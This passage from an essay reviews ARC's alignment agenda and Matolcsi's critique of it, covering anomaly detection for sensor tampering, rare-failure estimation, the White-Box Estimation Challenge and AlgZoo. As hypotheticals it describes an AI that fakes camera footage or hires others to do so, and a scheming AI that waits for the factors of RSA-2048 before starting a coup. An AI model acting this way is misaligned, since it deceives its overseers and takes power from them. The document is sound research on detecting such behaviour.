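The full plans produce identical footage, but only the tampering plan can make the cameras contradict each other when some of its actions are removed. To use this difference, ARC would need a powerful model that predicts what the cameras will show, and a way to get its prediction with some of the actions missing. The actions might be in a code that people can't read. If the predicted footage is contradictory for any subset of the actions, the system treats the plan as tampering. Matolcsi called the idea clever but had four doubts about it.

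Matolcsi couldn't see what it had to do with heuristic explanations. If the plan were in English, anyone could delete half the sentences. Even if the plan were unreadable, he expected that crude deletions, or random noise added to the AI's activations, would reveal some tampering. He supports such experiments, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", but they don't need ARC's theory.

A related experiment worked to some extent without that theory. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* (2023) describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's last layer. The researchers trained it to separate trusted examples from examples whose measurements contradicted each other. The probe sometimes also recognised cases where tampering had made every measurement look good.

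Matolcsi suspected that ARC had added the idea after finding that MAD failed on unfamiliar events, and asked anyone who knew the history to correct him. ARC's 2022 proposal already contained a similar idea based on explanations. The proposal adds a pressure plate under the diamond. However the diamond is protected, it affects both the plate and the camera, which explains why they agree. A robber who tampers with both has to produce each reading separately. ARC therefore wanted to check whether the explanation for the agreement in the trusted data still holds in the new case. A clever defence would pass, because the agreement still comes from the diamond. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what explanations look like.

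Matolcsi was less worried about the number of subsets, which doubles with every action and reaches about a trillion for a plan with 40 actions. He thought an efficient search could probably handle this.

An outside tamperer is harder to handle. Suppose the robber also wants to fake the cameras, and an honest AI defends the diamond and both cameras. Some subset of the AI's actions, taken alone, would protect camera 1 but leave the diamond and camera 2 exposed. The robber would then take the diamond and fake camera 2, so camera 1 would show an empty vault while camera 2 showed a diamond. The system would flag the AI even though it did nothing wrong. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote his critique.

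### When the AI gets someone else to do it

His remaining doubt was about an AI that hires people to tamper with the cameras, or builds another AI to do it. If the system removes the payment from the plan, the job probably doesn't happen and both cameras show an empty vault, so there is no contradiction to find.

As Matolcsi understood it, ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation might contain one statement that the hired people will fake camera 1 and another that they will fake camera 2, and removing one would produce a contradiction. He never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he had no idea whether the cameras would still agree if the system removed that fact.

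The explanation might not contain separate statements about the cameras. People can expect to find food in a shop without knowing where it comes from, because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves. ARC called this a teleological explanation, one that cites an agent's goal and competence but not its methods. Matolcsi thought any concise account of a world full of agents needs some steps like this. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI is honest or not. The same is true of "competent people were hired to make the cameras show a diamond".

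ARC can avoid this for the AI itself by working from its weights, but it has no weights for the people the AI hires. Matolcsi never found out how much of an explanation ARC would allow to be teleological.

Christiano agreed in 2026 that delegation is dangerous. If an AI builds another AI, he wrote, both people and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC offers no guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors. It hopes to help AIs that do research in the same way as human researchers, by developing good alignment techniques that they can use.

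That is a sensible limit on what ARC promises, but it only covers an honest AI that makes a mistake. Matolcsi's example also includes an AI that hires people because it expects them to fake the cameras. ARC's plan to record what a model learns during training might address this case. If the AI has learned that its contractors will cheat, the estimator would receive that fact too and could account for it when estimating the risk of catastrophe. ARC has not shown how to do this for facts about people.

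### Is there always a difference to find?

MAD also assumes that if two mechanisms are really different, an efficient program can tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this assumption is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

Its main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the program picks a smaller number a, raises it to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes whatever a is, and so do a few other numbers. One is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, or 561 − 1.

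An AI that had learned only this test could not tell 561 from a prime. If the AI's understanding of "the diamond is safe" were similarly limited, it could choose plans that tamper with the cameras without in any sense knowing that they do. Understanding the network wouldn't help, because no part of it would distinguish those plans from ones that keep the diamond safe.

Better tests for primes exist. One can show that 561 is not prime because 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and if 561 were prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 560 could have a square that does this. In every case ARC knew of where two mechanisms were clearly different, there was a known efficient test to separate them. But ARC saw no obvious way for a program to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically, and mathematicians lacked a better one until the 1970s. ARC argued that nearly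 every other approach to alignment would also need some further fact about tampering, so the problem would not be specific to MAD.

### Experiments on "quirky" language models

Other researchers have tried simpler forms of anomaly detection on real language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when "Bob" did. They then tried to detect when a model was using the faulty rule.

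The detectors learned what normal processing looks like from easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names, so the hard Alice questions were unfamiliar but harmless. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

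Among detectors trained only on trusted data, the best averaged 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When detectors could also use unlabelled test cases, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. Results varied widely between tasks, as these averages over all detectors show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
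| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked well on every model and task. Some failures occurred because Llama had barely learned the faulty rule, but detection was still close to chance on the sentiment task, where Llama had learned it. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but would need to improve before anyone relied on them in high-stakes settings.

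Most of these detectors measure how far a network's activations, or the estimated effects of its components, are from their usual pattern. None of them use heuristic explanations, so their results don't show whether ARC's version would work. But the results do show how easily a detector can react to the wrong kind of novelty. In the original version of the task, every normal question named Alice, so a detector could do well just by detecting that her name was missing. When the researchers varied the names, one standard detector on Mistral did the same or worse on every task except modular addition.

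## Can rare failures be estimated better than by sampling?

Matolcsi had even less hope for low probability estimation (LPE) than for MAD. Suppose developers can run a model on only 10,000 inputs, checking each output for catastrophe with a slow detector. If the model fails once in 100,000 inputs, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If it fails once in a trillion, they will almost certainly see none. So developers who see no failures can't tell which rate is right, even though over a billion uses the first would produce about 10,000 failures and the second probably none.

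ARC hopes to do better than sampling by splitting a rare event into more common parts. *Competing with sampling*, which ARC published later in 2025 than Matolcsi's posts, gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold. Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, gives an example less favorable to this approach. In it, an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, but each trait appears in only two of the 10,000 prompts.

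| | ARC's example | Matolcsi's example |
|---|---|---|
| How common each part is | 1 in a million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Joint rate if the parts are independent | 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Samples used | About 3 million in total, against 10¹⁸ for direct sampling | 10,000 |
| Reason to assume independence | Known from the structure of the model, detector and inputs | None |

The multiplied estimate is only as good as the assumption that the three traits are independent. Even if the true joint rate were 1 in 10,000, more than ten million times the estimate in the table, there would be about a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 prompts had all three traits. People who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. That correlation would be a fact about the world, so it can't be found in the model's weights unless the model has learned it.

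Here too, ARC aimed only to match the information the model contains. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but thought it left LPE with little everyday use, because a model usually contains no information about how often people will trigger its odd behaviour. ARC's newer plan to learn facts about the data from samples would help only if the traits occur together often enough for the correlation to appear in the samples.

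### Training against the estimate

Developers could also use the estimate in training without trusting it as a probability. One program would search for kinds of input on which the estimated risk is high, and training would then change the model to lower the estimate. This could work even when nobody can find a specific input that makes the model misbehave, which ordinary adversarial training requires.

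Matolcsi thought the idea promising and expected experiments with much simpler tools to be useful, but he doubted ARC's ambitious version. The searching program would have to describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks like a real input. It would also have to predict that the AI might misbehave somewhere in that distribution without being able to point to a case. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, because training favours any change that lowers it, even if the danger remains.

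His hardest case is an old example of Christiano's. An AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when Matolcsi wrote, and then it starts a coup. The AI can easily check the factors, so it will recognise them once somebody has enough computing power to find them. Developers can't put them in a test before then. If they generate random primes of the right length, the chance of hitting a correct one is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimator would give a negligible probability of a coup, and training against such a tiny signal probably wouldn't change the AI's plan. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated form of LPE, or to rely on MAD instead. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

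### Ten random words

Matolcsi's biggest worry was that LPE might not work at all. He asked readers to imagine giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A response can reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he couldn't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. Letting ChatGPT search the web would also bring back the problem of empirical regularities.

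ARC usually replied by appealing to the same standard, the model's own beliefs. Matolcsi could make sense of this for a scheming model that has estimated how likely it is to see its signal for a coup. But getting that estimate out of a model that wants to hide it is the ELK problem again. The information is in the model's reasoning when it plans, so he didn't see how tracking probabilities across many inputs would help. This is a strong objection to that standard, but it matters less if ARC can estimate the behaviour itself, as its later work attempts to do.

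### The first experiment on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested LPE on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. The task was to estimate how often the model would assign the highest probability to a particular next token.

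Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true frequencies. They then picked 256 target tokens for each kind of input, with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution counts for 1/1,000 as much. One method adjusted each token separately, and the other searched for combinations of tokens.

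The method closest to ARC's ideas, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the activations just before the model chooses a token. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so n runs provide n² artificial cases, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs.

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat naive sampling. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than naive sampling. Matolcsi called the paper "a negative result for our methods". ARC's only other result on LPE at the time was a theorem about a toy problem. Matolcsi had probably done most of the work on the theorem himself, and he thought its discussion section should make readers doubt that it had real applications.

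Wu and Hilton still had a reason to prefer methods like QLD. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare event, so training against its estimates amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which fails when those inputs are too hard to find. For example, nobody has a practical way to find an input that makes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, produce a chosen output. But treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output.

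A follow-up on the same models makes the ranking less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies, which nobody would know in real use, because their scoring formula is undefined at zero.

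Parulekar and Liu also built a new method that splits a rare event into stages. An event with probability one in a billion might become nine stages, each with a chance of one in ten given that the earlier ones have happened. This avoids assuming that the stages are independent, though it still relies on an approximate model of typical activations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat all the older methods on two of the models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more, QLD did better because its estimates tend to be too high. Wu and Hilton's formula is weighted this way, penalising an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. That may be right for a safety test, but which method is best depends on the weighting. The new method also relies on sampling, so its success doesn't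 support ARC's theory.

### The matching sampling principle

By late 2025, ARC had reorganised its work around a more concrete goal. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whatever random sampling can estimate, a mechanistic method can estimate at least as well with the same compute. A mechanistic method deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

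The formal version considers a network M with parameters θ, which takes a context c and a random input x. The context stands for the particular question someone asks about the network. For every type of network there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, so that for every error tolerance ε:

- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
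- Its average squared error is no worse than sampling's: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

Without the context, π could simply contain the answer. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the statement isn't fully precise. A stronger version also requires an algorithm that finds π alongside training, using at most a constant multiple of the training compute.

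ARC defends the principle by arguing that differences too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it comes from correlations between parts of the circuit, π can describe them. If the output depends on only ten bits of the input, and 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations happen to produce a 1, π can identify the ten bits and G can check the combinations.

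Low probability estimation (LPE) needs a method that does better than sampling, however. If an event has a probability of one in a trillion, always answering zero gives a smaller squared error than sampling 10,000 runs. LPE therefore depends on ARC's expectation that a method that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

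### Random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The weights are random, the inputs follow a bell curve, and the task is to estimate the network's average output.

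Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. It keeps track of cumulants, statistics that include the mean of each neuron, the covariance of each pair, and similar measures for larger groups. A setting K fixes the size of the largest group it tracks. Higher values usually improve the estimate but require more computation.

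Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the required accuracy is high enough. In tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer and the more common ReLU activation, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four.

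The method also worked on rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, it had a relative error under 30% for events with a probability of roughly 2 in a million. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million. This is much better evidence for LPE than ARC had when Matolcsi wrote, although it covers only untrained networks and inputs that follow a simple formula.

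The method also works badly on deep networks. It discards some information at every layer and calculates the next layer from what remains, so errors build up. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements fit this. With K = 3, going from 8 layers to 32 would make the error 64 times larger. Sampling doesn't accumulate errors this way. At width 256 with K = 4, the method was already starting to do worse than sampling at eight layers.

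In a random network, the statistics for large groups of neurons are small enough to ignore, but training could make them important. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method is only reliable on random networks, and the copy stops being random as it learns.

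### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders in a contest run with the company AIcrowd. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set out a harder task than the warm-up round. From 18 June, entrants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. They could use 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run it about 65,000 times in the ordinary way. This phase offered $50,000 in prizes.

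The leading published entries mostly relied on clever sampling. jamesrahenry (August 2026) surveyed the entrants' write-ups with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. Several of the best-scoring methods ran the network on a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly in all directions, instead of choosing inputs at random. They also used small trial runs to find neurons that almost never fire, and left those out to save compute.

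One of the strongest entries, from Team Puffi, added some mechanistic analysis to sampling. It calculated statistics for the first nine layers without sampling and used them to correct the sampled answer, which cut the error by 17.6%. Team Puffi also entered a purely mechanistic method. Its final score was about 18 times worse than that of the team's sampling entry, but its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's method at K = 3, and 48% lower than at K = 4 with about 1/200 of the compute.

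Another entrant proved that this kind of sampling is close to its limit for idealised, infinitely wide networks. For these networks, no fixed set of positively weighted inputs can improve on the best known set of the same size by more than about 0.02%. Further progress has to come from calculations that need less compute or from methods that adapt to the particular network. ARC's prediction could still be right, but nobody had published a purely mechanistic method that came close to the best sampling entries.

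The write-ups may not represent the whole field. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post that jamesrahenry was updating, one entrant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and almost none of those had a public explanation. The organisers removed two top leaderboard entries whose accuracy no published technique could explain. As of 18 August, the organisers had not announced the results on held-out networks.

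ARC offered separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling. The networks in Phase 2 should also suit mechanistic methods better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and gives a submission deadline of 17 October. Their ratio of depth to width is one eighth of that in Phase 1, so if Wu and colleagues' conjecture holds, the error of ARC's method at K = 3 should be about 512 times smaller.

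### Matolcsi's test

Random networks haven't learned anything, so even complete success on them wouldn't show that ARC can explain what a model has learned. Matolcsi proposed a more relevant test, saying he would be greatly impressed by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different tasks.

ARC has published a suitable set of networks, called *AlgZoo*. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on four kinds of simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi was one of the researchers who worked on them. ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy as an explanation, and judges it by comparing its error with the error from sampling with the same compute.

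The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, by checking the few regions in which the model is linear. Checking every region of a 32-parameter model would have taken too much work, so ARC used shortcuts and roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model.

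One test case is a model with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Several of them compute the largest number seen so far with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But they couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the trained model's accuracy well, and ARC has asked other researchers to try.

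So ARC has not yet met Matolcsi's test, which requires one method that works for several tasks. ARC analysed even its successful cases largely by hand, using different shortcuts for different models. Christiano wrote in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He has said that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks, but he seems to have meant that it cannot do so with a method that could scale, since ARC already claims to understand the tiniest ones.

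Matolcsi thinks a failure of the plan could well come to light within 6 to 12 months, a period that runs into 2027. He gives such a short period because the plan now makes a specific, testable claim, and AlgZoo, whose inputs are exactly defined, is an obvious place to test it.
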